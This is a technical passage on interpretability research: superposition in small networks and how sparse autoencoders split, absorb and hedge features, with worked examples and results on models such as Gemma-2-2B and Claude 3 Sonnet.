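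Keeping the average number of errors low takes more width than getting every output right on almost every input, because errors come in clusters. The pairs that contain a given feature all use the same reading of it, so one bad reading can make many outputs wrong at once. If one input in 1,000 causes a million errors and the rest cause none, the average is 1,000 errors per input, but the network is perfect on 99.9 per cent of inputs. In one of Li and colleagues' simulations, every output was correct in all 4,096 random trials, although the calculated average was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ errors.

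These results assume that the active features are selected at random, so their interference partly cancels and grows only as √k. In the worst case it grows as k, and a layer needs a width of about k² log n to guarantee correct answers for every combination. Garg and colleagues found the same growth for reading stored features. With 100 active features, this is about 100 times the width needed for random combinations, ignoring constants. A layer too narrow for the worst case could therefore still work well on ordinary text, but features in real text are correlated, and Li and colleagues' results do not cover learned directions.

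### The compressed-computation dispute

The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Braun and colleagues (2025) seemed to have a case where it did, in a network with 100 inputs and 50 ReLU neurons trained to compute the ReLU of every input. The obvious solution is to give 50 inputs a neuron each and ignore the other 50. When an active input is equally likely to have any value between −1 and 1, ignoring it gives an average squared error of 1/6, so the average over all 100 inputs is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error, which suggested that its neurons were computing more than 50 functions.

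Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to another part of the design. The network also had a residual connection, which copies the input directly to the output. Because the inputs lay along random directions that were only nearly perpendicular, each copied value included small amounts of the others. The hidden layer could reduce the loss by cancelling this mixing. In effect, its target was not ReLU(x) but

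y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M describes the correction.

When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing by setting M to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious solution on sparse inputs. The mixing might only have helped training find a good solution, which the network could then keep without it. To test this, they took a network trained with the mixing and continued training it without the mixing, and its loss immediately returned to that of the obvious solution. Increasing the mixing from zero improved the loss up to a point, and the neurons mostly worked in the 50 directions where the combined effect of the copy and the correction was strongest. They could not fully explain the trained weights, but these results are strong evidence that the advantage came from the mixing.

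Heimersheim also worked on a follow-up, *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026), which removed the residual connection and minimised the fourth power of each error instead of its square. An error of 1 adds as much to the loss as 100 errors of 0.1 when errors are squared, but as much as 10,000 when they are raised to the fourth power. Ignoring half the inputs therefore raises the loss much more than making small errors on all of them.

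Under the squared loss, their network still learned only half of the functions. Under the fourth-power loss, it learned all 100 about equally well. The best solution they tried without shared neurons had about 26 times the trained network's loss. All five exponents they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect.

Each input had large positive weights to five to seven neurons and small negative weights to the rest. The researchers call the set of neurons with large weights the input's codeword. Each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codewords. The output weights roughly reversed this code, so the network read each function from about the same neurons that its input activated.

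Several interventions support this description:

- The researchers moved the activation values produced by one input onto the neurons in another input's codeword. For every pair of codewords of equal length, the strongest output was then the one for the second input.
- Replacing the output weights with weights calculated by inverting the input weights raised the loss by only 15 per cent.
- A rebuilt network kept the learned codewords but had just three adjustable numbers, one for the large weights, one for the small weights and one for the scale of the output. Its loss was 13 per cent higher than the original's.
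- Artificial codewords worked about as well as the learned ones if each had five neurons, every neuron had the same number of inputs and the codewords overlapped as little as possible. The loss was then 12 per cent higher than the original's, compared with 67 per cent higher before the researchers reduced the overlap.

Sharing makes the network underestimate its answers. With a single active input, the output was about 81 per cent of the correct value. Smaller outputs reduce the false signals that reach the many inactive functions. Some of the variation in the weights remains unexplained, but the interventions are strong evidence that this small network computes in superposition. The outcome depends on the training objective, because the same network trained on squared errors did not compute in superposition.

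### A feature on several neurons is still one feature

This network represents each input as a single feature direction spread across five or more neurons. Someone who examined the neurons one at a time might think the network had split the input into several features. If "punctuation" has a codeword of five neurons, for example, their activations rise and fall together, as those of duplicated neurons do. The five aren't redundant, though, because each also helps represent about ten other features, mostly in different combinations. The active feature can therefore be identified from the pattern across the five neurons but not from one neuron alone. Spreading features this way limits interference, since two five-neuron codewords that share one neuron have a cosine similarity of only 0.2.

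If the network had split punctuation into commas, full stops and question marks, each mark would have its own codeword. Silencing a neuron would help distinguish this from a single feature spread over five neurons. With a single feature, losing one of the five should weaken the response to every mark by roughly a fifth, while with three features, the loss should mainly affect the marks whose codewords include that neuron.

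Computation can also create real sub-features. In the eight-feature example, let A be "comma", B "inside quotation marks" and C "in a list". A comma alone activates no neurons, because the bias keeps a neuron inactive unless two of its inputs are active. With no other features active, a comma inside quotation marks activates ABCD, ABEF and ABGH, and a comma in a list activates ABCD, ACEG and ACFH. The two patterns share one neuron, so their cosine similarity is 1/3. The average similarity is only 1/15 when the two patterns come from pairs with no feature in common.

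An SAE trained on these neurons could find seven related latents for commas in different contexts but no latent for commas in general. In that case, the split would come from the network's own computation. A random layer also contains readable combinations, so the seven combinations would matter to the network only if later layers used them.

### What a test on a language model would need

Researchers do not know in advance which functions a layer of a language model computes, just as they do not know which features it stores. To show that the layer computes in superposition, they would have to identify these functions, then show that the functions outnumber the neurons and that later layers use them. Many successful probes would not be enough to show this.

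The theory may also fit language models poorly. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a large fraction of a real network's features are sparse, and they note that some features may take more than two values. Language models are also not trained with the fourth-power loss, so it is unclear whether their training penalises large errors strongly enough to favour sharing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether the codes they found would appear in deeper networks or with more realistic tasks.

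Hänni and colleagues cite one result from a language model, which they regard as only weak evidence of error correction. Heimersheim and Mendel (2023) found that small changes to an activation vector in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, often had little effect on the output. Error correction would produce this pattern.

A version of the codeword swap would be a more direct test. Researchers could replace one feature's pattern of activations with another's and check whether the model behaves as if the second feature were present. But the patterns would have to come from an SAE or a similar tool, so any errors in that tool would carry over into the test.

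## Why sparse autoencoders split one concept into several latents

When researchers train SAEs of different widths on the same layer, a concept with one latent in the narrowest SAE often has several in the wider ones. Bricken and colleagues thought that the wider SAEs captured finer distinctions that the network itself makes. But the training objective can also reward splitting when the network has a general feature for the concept, and even when the concept has no sub-features.

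### One concept at several widths

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes with the same sparsity penalty and compared their latents for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary of 512 latents had one base64 latent, which seemed to respond to every base64 token. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, which together covered about the same tokens, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more.

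Of the three, one responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. These two predicted similar next tokens, except that the digit latent gave far less weight to another digit. Bricken and colleagues traced this difference to how the model's text is divided into tokens. Neighbouring digits usually form a single token, so a token with one digit suggests that the next character is not a digit. The third latent followed no obvious rule at first, but turned out to respond to base64 strings that encode ordinary text, including one that encodes six spaces in a row.

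Latents for technical writing split in a similar way. In the narrowest dictionary, a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose made general terms such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. The dictionary of 16,384 latents had separate latents for "the" in machine learning, which made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and in abstract algebra, which made "quotient" and "subgroup" more likely. Latents could also merge from one width to the next, so these families did not form a neat tree.

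In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found splitting in a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on its middle layer. San Francisco had one latent in the smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest.

Wider dictionaries also had latents for concepts that the narrowest one seemed to lack. Near the San Francisco latents, the two wider dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes, but none of the closest latents in the narrowest dictionary seemed related to earthquakes. A cluster of latents can therefore grow even if no existing latent splits.

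Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how common the concept was. Templeton and colleagues searched the three dictionaries for latents dedicated to particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept had an even chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, meaning those that became active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 65 per cent of the latents in the widest dictionary were dead, which left about 12 million live ones, so a concept had an even chance there if it appeared a little less than once in 12 million tokens. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of them.

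### The case for real sub-features

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited width would return an ideal set of "true features". On this view, the network stores many similar features close together, and a narrow dictionary covers each cluster with a few broad latents. A wider dictionary would separate the features in each cluster.

The conjecture may also explain why the features in a cluster have similar directions. A network might have several features for full stops in different contexts that all lead it to predict a space followed by a capital letter. Since these features have similar effects on the output, they may need similar patterns of neuron activity. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues had features that occurred together, but none that shared effects.

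In small dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found broad latents that responded to a single token wherever it occurred, such as a P at the start of a word. These looked stranger than the narrow latents. The network could predict what usually follows a P without using this layer, so there was little reason for the layer to have such a feature. Larger dictionaries had many P latents, each for a different context and with different predictions. The single broad P latent may have appeared because the dictionary was too small.

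If the conjecture is right, researchers do not need to find the "correct" dictionary width. A narrow dictionary would summarize the network's features, and a wide one would show them in more detail.

### How the sparsity penalty favours combined latents

Suppose that a network has a general punctuation feature with direction c, and separate features for the comma, full stop and question mark with directions u₁, u₂ and u₃. All four directions have length one and are perpendicular to one another. On a punctuation mark, the activation vector is

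h = c + uᵢ

None of the four features is active on the remaining tokens. If the data lacked these tokens, the SAE could supply c through its learned offset without reducing sparsity.

One possible dictionary has a latent for each of the four features. On a comma, the latents for c and u₁ each have an activation of 1, so L0 (the number of active latents) and L1 (the sum of their activations) are both 2.

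Another dictionary has only three latents, with the directions

dᵢ = (c + uᵢ) / √2

Dividing by √2 gives each direction a length of one. On a comma, the first latent alone reconstructs the vector exactly if its activation is √2.

| Dictionary | Latents | Reconstruction error | L0 on a mark | L1 on a mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General latent and three specific ones | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Three combined latents | 3 | 0 | 1 | √2, or about 1.41 |

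The combined dictionary is sparser by both measures and needs fewer latents. An ordinary SAE encoder can produce the right activations, because ReLU(√2 uᵢ · h) is √2 on the matching mark and zero on every other token. Training can therefore remove the general latent even though the network has a general feature. The three remaining latents have pairwise cosine similarities of 1/2 and match the pattern Bussmann and colleagues described.

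Combining the latents lowers the L1 even when the general and specific features differ in strength. If their contributions have lengths p and q, separate latents give an L1 of p + q, and a combined latent gives √(p² + q²). The second is always smaller, just as the longest side of a right-angled triangle is shorter than the other two sides together. The reduction is 29 per cent when the lengths are equal and 21 per cent when the general feature is three times as strong. Training an SAE with a fixed number of active latents similarly encourages combining, because merging two latents makes room for another.

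If punctuation sometimes occurs without any of the three specific features, the SAE may keep a general punctuation latent that fails to fire on the common marks, an effect described in the next section.

Giving each combination of independently varying features its own latent takes more latents than representing the features separately, so a wider dictionary has room for more of these combinations. Suppose the three marks can each appear in four kinds of text, and each kind has its own feature. Representing the marks and kinds of text separately would take seven latents, while representing every combination would take twelve. The five extra latents could instead represent features that the dictionary lacks.

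Frequency determines which use of a latent lowers the loss more. With λ = 0.1 and features of length one, a combined latent lowers the loss by about 0.056 each time it replaces two separate latents. A latent for a missing feature lowers it by about 0.90 each time the feature occurs. The combined latent is therefore the better use if the combination occurs at least 16 times as often as the missing feature. This may help explain why the widest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had eleven San Francisco latents but apparently none for some London boroughs. But eleven real sub-features could have produced the same result if they were common enough.

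### Splitting without any sub-features

In the punctuation example, the specific features were real and the SAE left out only the general one. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) showed that the SAE objective can favour many latents even when there are no sub-features.

One experiment trained SAEs on artificial activation vectors from two clouds of points in 100 dimensions, centred on μ and −μ, where μ has length two. Each point was one of these centres plus normally distributed noise with a variance of one in every dimension. Apart from the noise, the points differed only in which cloud they came from, so two latents, one pointing towards each centre, would seem to be enough. SAEs with only two latents learned approximately this solution when λ was between about 1 and 3.

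The researchers then built an untrained dictionary of 1,000 latents, drawing its directions at random from the same two clouds. They gave every latent the same offset and adjusted the size of the encoder weights for each value of λ. This dictionary had a lower total loss than the best two-latent one across the range of penalties they compared. SAEs trained on the same data with many latents also used many of them.

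The random dictionary can do better because it reconstructs some of the noise. The squared length of a point averages 104, and 99 of that comes from noise perpendicular to the line between the two centres. Two latents along that line cannot reconstruct any of that noise.

To see why almost any extra direction can help, add a latent whose direction d has length one and is perpendicular to that line. If a point's noise along d is t, giving the latent an activation of z changes the loss by

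(t − z)² − t² + λz

For t > λ/2, the best activation is z = t − λ/2, which lowers the loss by (t − λ/2)². Normally distributed noise sometimes exceeds any threshold, so the latent helps on some points however large λ is. With λ = 2, it helps on 16 per cent of points. Adding one latent for each end of all 99 perpendicular directions, 198 in total, lowers the average loss by about 15, even though these latents represent only chance variation.

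An SAE for a language model may have many similar opportunities to lower its loss. Templeton and colleagues' reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. A wider dictionary can reduce the loss by capturing part of this remainder, whether or not that part contains features the model uses.

Makelov and colleagues also found splitting in GPT-2 small. They gave it sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". The correct name can be either the first or the second name in the sentence. The researchers trained SAEs on the activations of an attention head that helps the model copy the correct name. The SAEs spread this binary attribute over at least ten latents. Each latent responded to a small set of sentences with the names in the same order.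 The sets barely overlapped, and the researchers could find no clear meaning in them.

These latents could have represented other information instead. The repeated name, John in the example, also affected what the head did, but no dictionary, at sizes up to 8,192 latents, had good matches for more than 22 of the 216 possible repeated names. Makelov and colleagues found that the repeated names had slightly weaker features than the names the model should predict, and that SAEs tended to favour stronger features.

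Overfitting does not seem to fully explain the split. SAEs trained from different random starting points, or on different sets of sentences, produced order latents that were more similar than chance would predict. Makelov and colleagues cautioned that the split might not be a failure, because a binary attribute obvious to a person may not belong in the best sparse description of the model's activations.

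Still, the model can use the order of the names as a single attribute. The 2024 version of *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* averaged activations to obtain one vector for each order, then replaced one vector with the other in groups of attention heads involved in the task. More than 80 per cent of the time, the model predicted the same word as it did with activations inserted from a sentence with the names in the other order. Changing the model's answer did not require ten separate edits, though the model may also make finer distinctions.

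### What the two readings predict

One reading is that a wider dictionary resolves real sub-features, and the other is that splitting is an artefact of the SAE's objective. They lead to different predictions:

| Observation | Finer resolution | Artefact of the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Further widening | Splitting stops once every feature has a latent | Splitting continues as long as extra latents lower the loss |
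| Inputs that activate a fragment | They share a property that the network represents | They may have nothing in common beyond the original concept |
| Effects on the network's output | Fragments differ in ways that suit their contexts | Fragments may differ only by noise, or may share the effect of a missing general feature |
| A change in the sparsity penalty | The same fragments tend to return | The concept may split differently or stay whole |

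The base64 latents fit the resolution reading well, because distinguishing letters from digits helps the model predict the next token. The name-order latents in GPT-2 fit the artefact reading better. The same dictionary could contain both kinds of splitting, so we can infer little about other families of latents from one that is well understood.

Latents can share a general feature even if they affect the output differently. In the punctuation example, the comma and full-stop latents would affect the network's predictions differently because u₁ and u₂ are real features, but both latents would also include c. Deleting c from the network's activations would show whether later layers use it. If they do, the deletion should affect all three marks similarly. Comparing dictionaries of different widths and training runs gives further evidence, which a later section covers.

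Even an unlimited dictionary might not return the true features. Suppose an SAE reconstructs h exactly using unit-length directions, ignoring the learned offset. The sum of its activations is at least the length of h, because a path of several steps can't be shorter than the straight line between its ends. A dictionary with a separate latent for every activation vector reaches this minimum with only one latent active at a time. If the vectors all have the same length, an ordinary ReLU encoder can give each its own latent. With enough latents, the objective would therefore favour memorising the training data over describing it with reusable features. Real dictionaries are far too narrow for this, but the same incentive could still affect how they represent the most common combinations of features.

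A lower loss is therefore weak evidence that a wider dictionary has found more real features. Templeton and colleagues used the training loss as a guide to quality because dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents, but they acknowledged that it was imperfect. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although their reconstructions explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Shi and colleagues also warn that an SAE can do well on standard evaluations while splitting one feature of the network into several latents.

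The shape of a concept in activation space may also cause splitting. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can pick out a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates the concept's examples from all other inputs. If ordinary words lay between the commas and the question marks, no single latent could respond to all the punctuation and nothing else. The SAE might then need several latents for punctuation even without a sparsity penalty.

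Extra latents do not always solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues also considered groups of latents that identify a concept by all being active at once. The region where this happens is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line between any two of its points. A group therefore cannot separate commas from other punctuation marks if some of those marks lie between commas. A dictionary of any width could at best represent a real non-convex sub-feature in pieces.

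## Absorption and hedging

An SAE can have a latent for a general concept and still misrepresent it. In absorption, the general latent doesn't activate on some inputs that have the concept, because a more specific latent supplies the general direction instead. In hedging, the latent for one feature includes part of another. Both errors arise when features are correlated, but absorption comes from the sparsity penalty and hedging from the reconstruction error.

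### How absorption lowers the penalty

Unlike the general feature in the earlier punctuation example, many general features sometimes occur without a specific one. Let the parent feature be "starts with S", with direction w₁, and the child feature be "is the word *short*", with direction w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. The activation vector is w₁ + w₂ on "short", w₁ on other words beginning with S, and zero elsewhere. Let p₁₁ be the probability that both features are active and p₁₀ the probability that only the parent is.

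Chanin and colleagues analysed an SAE with two latents and no offsets, whose weights depend on a number δ between 0 and 1:

| Latent | Encoder weights | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | w₁ − δw₂ | w₁ |
| Child | w₂ | w₂ + δw₁ |

On an ordinary S word, the parent latent has an activation of 1 and the child latent is silent. On "short", their activations are 1 − δ and 1, so the reconstruction is

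(1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂

This is exact for every δ. The average sparsity penalty, leaving out the factor λ, is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

It falls from 2p₁₁ + p₁₀ at δ = 0, where each latent represents one feature, to p₁₁ + p₁₀ at δ = 1. At δ = 1, the parent latent activates on every S word except "short", and the child latent's direction is the sum of both features.

Part of this saving comes from the decoder. The child latent's direction grows from length 1 to √2 as δ rises, and a longer direction needs a smaller activation. If every decoder direction must have length one, the child latent's activation on "short" has to be √(1 + δ²), and the penalty becomes

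p₁₁(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + p₁₀

This also decreases throughout the range from δ = 0 to δ = 1, where it equals √2 p₁₁ + p₁₀. The saving shrinks from p₁₁ to about 0.59p₁₁.

Shi and colleagues point out that the original proof compares only SAEs in this one family, so it does not show that the best SAE absorbs. For this example, the lower bound from the previous section extends the comparison to every exact reconstruction with unit-length directions and no offset. The activations must add up to at least the length of the vector, which is 1 for w₁ and √2 for w₁ + w₂. Full absorption reaches both minimums, so no other exact reconstruction has a lower penalty.

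Limiting the number of active latents in an SAE similarly favors absorption. If only one latent can be active on "short", using the child latent leaves a squared error of (1 − δ)², which is zero under full absorption (δ = 1).

This argument does not require a shortage of dimensions. The two features are perpendicular, and the SAE has a latent for each. Absorption is therefore not evidence that the network uses superposition.

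### Absorption in artificial data

Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with four latents on artificial 50-dimensional vectors made from four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only together with another, the SAE learned the absorbing solution for that pair and still recovered the other two.

Absorption was only partial when the strength of the parent feature varied. A single combined direction fixes the ratio of parent to child, so the parent latent has to correct the reconstruction when the parent is unusually strong. With both features at strength 1, the parent latent's activation was 0.22. It fell to 0.12 when the parent's strength was 0.9, and to zero at 0.75.

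Absorption also occurred without a strict hierarchy. When the child feature occurred with the parent 95 per cent of the time and alone otherwise, the parent latent's activation was 1.00 when the parent occurred alone but 0.67 when both occurred. Checking only whether the latent was active would miss this weaker form of absorption.

### The first-letter task

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using a concept whose correct labels they knew, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples of words with their first letters, then a new word, and recorded the activation vector on that word. For each letter they trained a linear probe on these vectors and used it as the reference for what the layer contained. They then searched for matching latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind.

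No SAE had a latent that matched the probes' accuracy. Latents in the sparsest SAEs rarely responded to the wrong words but missed many right ones, while latents in the least sparse SAEs had the opposite problem.

One SAE for layer 3, with about 16,000 latents, had a clear "starts with S" latent. Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 means no missed words and no false alarms. This latent did not activate on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. Instead, a different latent activated, which responded to variants such as "short" and "SHORT".

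The "short" latent had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it activated on "short" about five times as strongly as the main latent typically activates, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

A child feature much stronger than its parent would produce a low similarity. If the probe's direction is the parent's, a cosine of 0.12 means that the rest of the "short" direction is about 8.3 times as long as the parent part. Separate parent and child latents would then need activations of 1 and 8.27, a total of 9.27, while a single combined latent would need 8.33. Absorption therefore removes 94 per cent of the activation that a separate parent latent would add, compared with 59 per cent when the two features are equally strong. This makes strong, word-specific latents especially likely to absorb weak general features.

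To test whether the model used this component, Shi and colleagues set latents to zero one at a time and measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. They report that zeroing the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by more than 0.5. When they first removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, zeroing what remained had no significant effect, so the model was using the part of that latent that pointed along "starts with S".

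Someone using the main latent as a detector could miss the gap at "short", because the latent's strongest activations all look right. Chanin and colleagues give bias and deceptive behaviour as examples where such gaps would be serious. Absorption may also explain some of their editing results. When they tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for one letter and switching on the latent for another, the edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others.

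### How often absorption occurs

To estimate how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues first had to distinguish it from ordinary splitting. They trained classifiers that used one latent, then two, and so on. If an extra latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split concept. The upper- and lower-case L latents counted as a split, with a rise of about 0.08. An absorbing latent usually adds too little to reach the threshold because it covers only a few words.

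They then examined words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main latents. They counted a word as absorbed if one latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

The absorption rate was higher in SAEs with about 65,000 latents than in those with about 16,000, and higher in sparser SAEs. Shi and colleagues report average rates of up to about 0.35. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in SAEs they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including SAEs that limit the number of active latents instead of penalising activity.

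The measure misses absorption shared among several latents and cases where the main latent is weakly active, so Chanin and colleagues think it underestimates the true rate. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has by then moved the letter information to the position where the model gives its answer. Shi and colleagues add that the thresholds were set by hand and that there is no estimate of false positives. The survey covers only one spelling task, and concepts with fewer or weaker children might behave differently.

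According to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), a later version in the SAEBench test suite uses each latent's contribution to the probe's direction instead of the deletion step. This allows tests in later layers, but it no longer provides direct evidence that the model uses what the latent contributes.

### Why narrow dictionaries mix features

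A dictionary with fewer latents than the network has features must leave some features out. Ideally, each latent would still represent one feature and ignore the missing ones. But if the features are correlated, latents that mix them reconstruct the activation vectors better.

Suppose an SAE has one latent, which is on whenever feature 1 is active and off otherwise, always with the same activation. When the latent is off, the best reconstruction is the average activation vector without feature 1, which the learned offset can supply. When it is on, the best reconstruction is the average vector with feature 1. The latent has to supply the difference:

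w₁ + [P(2 | 1) − P(2 | not 1)] w₂

Here P(2 | 1) is the probability that feature 2 is active when feature 1 is active, and P(2 | not 1) is the probability that feature 2 is active when feature 1 is not. The latent contains none of feature 2 only if these probabilities are equal.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained one-latent SAEs on artificial data with two perpendicular features. Their results have the signs that this formula predicts:

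| Relation between the features | P(2 \| 1) | P(2 \| not 1) | Predicted share of feature 2 | Trained latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Feature 1 only |
| Feature 2 is a child of feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Includes some of feature 2 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Includes some of feature 2 if the sparsity penalty is weak |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Includes a negative amount of feature 2 |

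In the parent and child case, the trained latent contained about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1, slightly more than the formula gives. The formula assumes a fixed activation, but a real latent can respond more strongly when both features are active. Suppose its encoder and decoder both use the direction w₁ cos θ + w₂ sin θ, with no offset. The average squared error is then

p₁₀ sin²θ + p₁₁(1 − sin 2θ)

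and it is smallest when

tan 2θ = 2p₁₁ / p₁₀

In this experiment p₁₁ was 0.05 and p₁₀ was 0.20, which gives an angle of about 13 degrees and a ratio of 0.24. Mixing lowers the error from 0.05 to 0.038.

A sparsity penalty does little to prevent this mixing. At θ = 0, turning the latent slightly towards feature 2 changes the total loss at a rate of p₁₁(λ − 2), so some mixing lowers the loss whenever λ is below 2. When λ is 2 or more, a latent for feature 1 alone does not lower the loss. Chanin and colleagues likewise found that a penalty with λ = 0.1 left the best mixture unchanged. The penalty can help prevent mixing when the features are positively correlated but feature 2 also occurs alone, because mixing then makes the latent active more often.

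With a second latent, the SAE recovered both features exactly in the two cases where the features were correlated but not parent and child, so the mixing in those cases came from the shortage of latents. A second latent doesn't help a parent and child in the same way, because it makes absorption possible.

### Hedging in language models

Chanin and colleagues had to look for hedging in language models indirectly. If a latent contains part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones. As a control, they continued training the original SAE on the same text, and subtracted the movement expected along random directions. They call the result the hedging degree.

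Among SAEs with between 128 and 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much higher in the narrow ones, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, and was still above zero in the widest. The choice of layer had little effect.

One case study added a single latent to an SAE that had 8,192. The new latent responded to code that loads style sheets into web pages. Among the existing latents, the one that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link style sheets. The "rel" latent had apparently included part of the style-sheet feature before that feature had a latent of its own.

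The hedging degree measures the size of each movement but not whether a latent gained or lost the new direction. A high value therefore shows that the old latents depended on what the dictionary left out, but it does not identify the correct directions.

### Too few active latents

Mixing can also occur in a dictionary wide enough to have a latent for every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Sparse but Wrong* that this happens when L0, the average number of active latents, is lower than the average number of active features. The SAE then cannot use all the latents it needs on each input, so the active latents also partly represent features whose own latents are inactive.

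In one experiment, five artificial features were each active 40 per cent of the time, so an average of two were active per input. The first was positively correlated with the other four. The researchers started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on a component of the first feature. When the researchers made the correlations negative, those latents took on a negative component of it instead.

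A larger experiment had 50 features, with 11 active on average:

| L0 of the SAE | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixed several features |
| 11 | The SAE recovered all the features |
| 18 | Some latents mixed features, but many were correct |

At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct features had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, and here they would have chosen the wrong dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training does not settle on it, whatever the starting point.

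In their experiments, starting training with too low an L0 caused errors that persisted after L0 was corrected. An SAE whose L0 rose from 2 to the correct value of 11 kept many wrong latents, while one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 recovered the features.

A small shortage of active latents may also have contributed to one of the absorption results. Chanin and colleagues tested an SAE with a fixed L0 of 2 on artificial data whose stated probabilities imply about 2.14 active features per input on average.

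For real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the L0 at which the decoder directions are least similar, since mixing makes them more alike. This method found the correct L0 in the artificial data. In Gemma-2-2B, the L0 it selected agreed with the one at which small sets of latents worked best as classifiers. They concluded that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. However, the artificial features were perpendicular, and a real network's features may not be. If related features share a component in the network, the dictionary with the least similar directions is not necessarily the most accurate.

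A strong sparsity penalty can also make an SAE replace several child latents with one for the parent. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this outcome absorption too, although it is almost the reverse of a parent latent with gaps. Suppose k children are active at once, and each contributes the parent's direction plus a perpendicular part of length α. If the SAE pays λ for each active latent, separate child latents cost λk, while a single parent latent costs λ plus an error of α²k. The parent latent is cheaper when

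λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With two active children and α = 1, using the parent latent gives a lower loss only if λ exceeds 2. With only one active child, it never gives a lower loss. This effect could therefore merge related topics in a passage, but not the comma and the full stop, because a single token can't be both.

### The trade-off over width

Absorption and hedging respond to width in opposite ways:

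| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Sparsity penalty or limit | Reconstruction error |
| Latents | Both features have one | At least one feature lacks one |
| Relation between features | Parent and child, or nearly so | Any correlation |
| Effect on the general latent | Its encoder excludes the child, but its decoder direction stays clean | Its encoder and decoder both include part of the child |
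| Wider dictionary | Usually more absorption | Less hedging |

The punctuation example shows how one error gives way to the other. Suppose that half of all punctuation marks are commas, 40 per cent are full stops and 10 per cent are question marks. The network has the same four perpendicular features as before. Each latent has a fixed activation when it is on, and only one latent is on at a time. The best direction for a latent is then the average of the vectors it has to reconstruct:

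| Latents for punctuation | Best directions | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | punctuation + 0.5 comma + 0.4 full stop + 0.1 question mark | 0.58 |
| 2 | punctuation + comma; punctuation + 0.8 full stop + 0.2 question mark | 0.16 |
| 3 | punctuation + comma; punctuation + full stop; punctuation + question mark | 0 |

With one latent, the SAE detects punctuation in general, but the latent's direction leans towards commas. With two, the more general latent doesn't activate on commas and leans towards full stops, so it resembles both absorption and hedging. With three, the SAE learns the complete split described earlier. It has no latent for punctuation alone at any width.

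Having more latents than features can cause further problems, even when the features are uncorrelated. *Broken Latents*, an earlier set of experiments with artificial data, includes an SAE with eight latents trained on four independent features. Two of the four spare latents died, one duplicated another latent, and the last represented two of the features together. When both of those features were active, their separate latents did not activate.

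Narrowing the dictionary to remove absorption therefore adds hedging. The absorption rate counts missed words in a spelling task, while the hedging degree measures movements of decoder directions, so the published measurements can't be compared directly to find the best compromise. Methods that train general and specific latents together, described in a later section, are designed to reduce both errors.

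### When a mixed latent may be right

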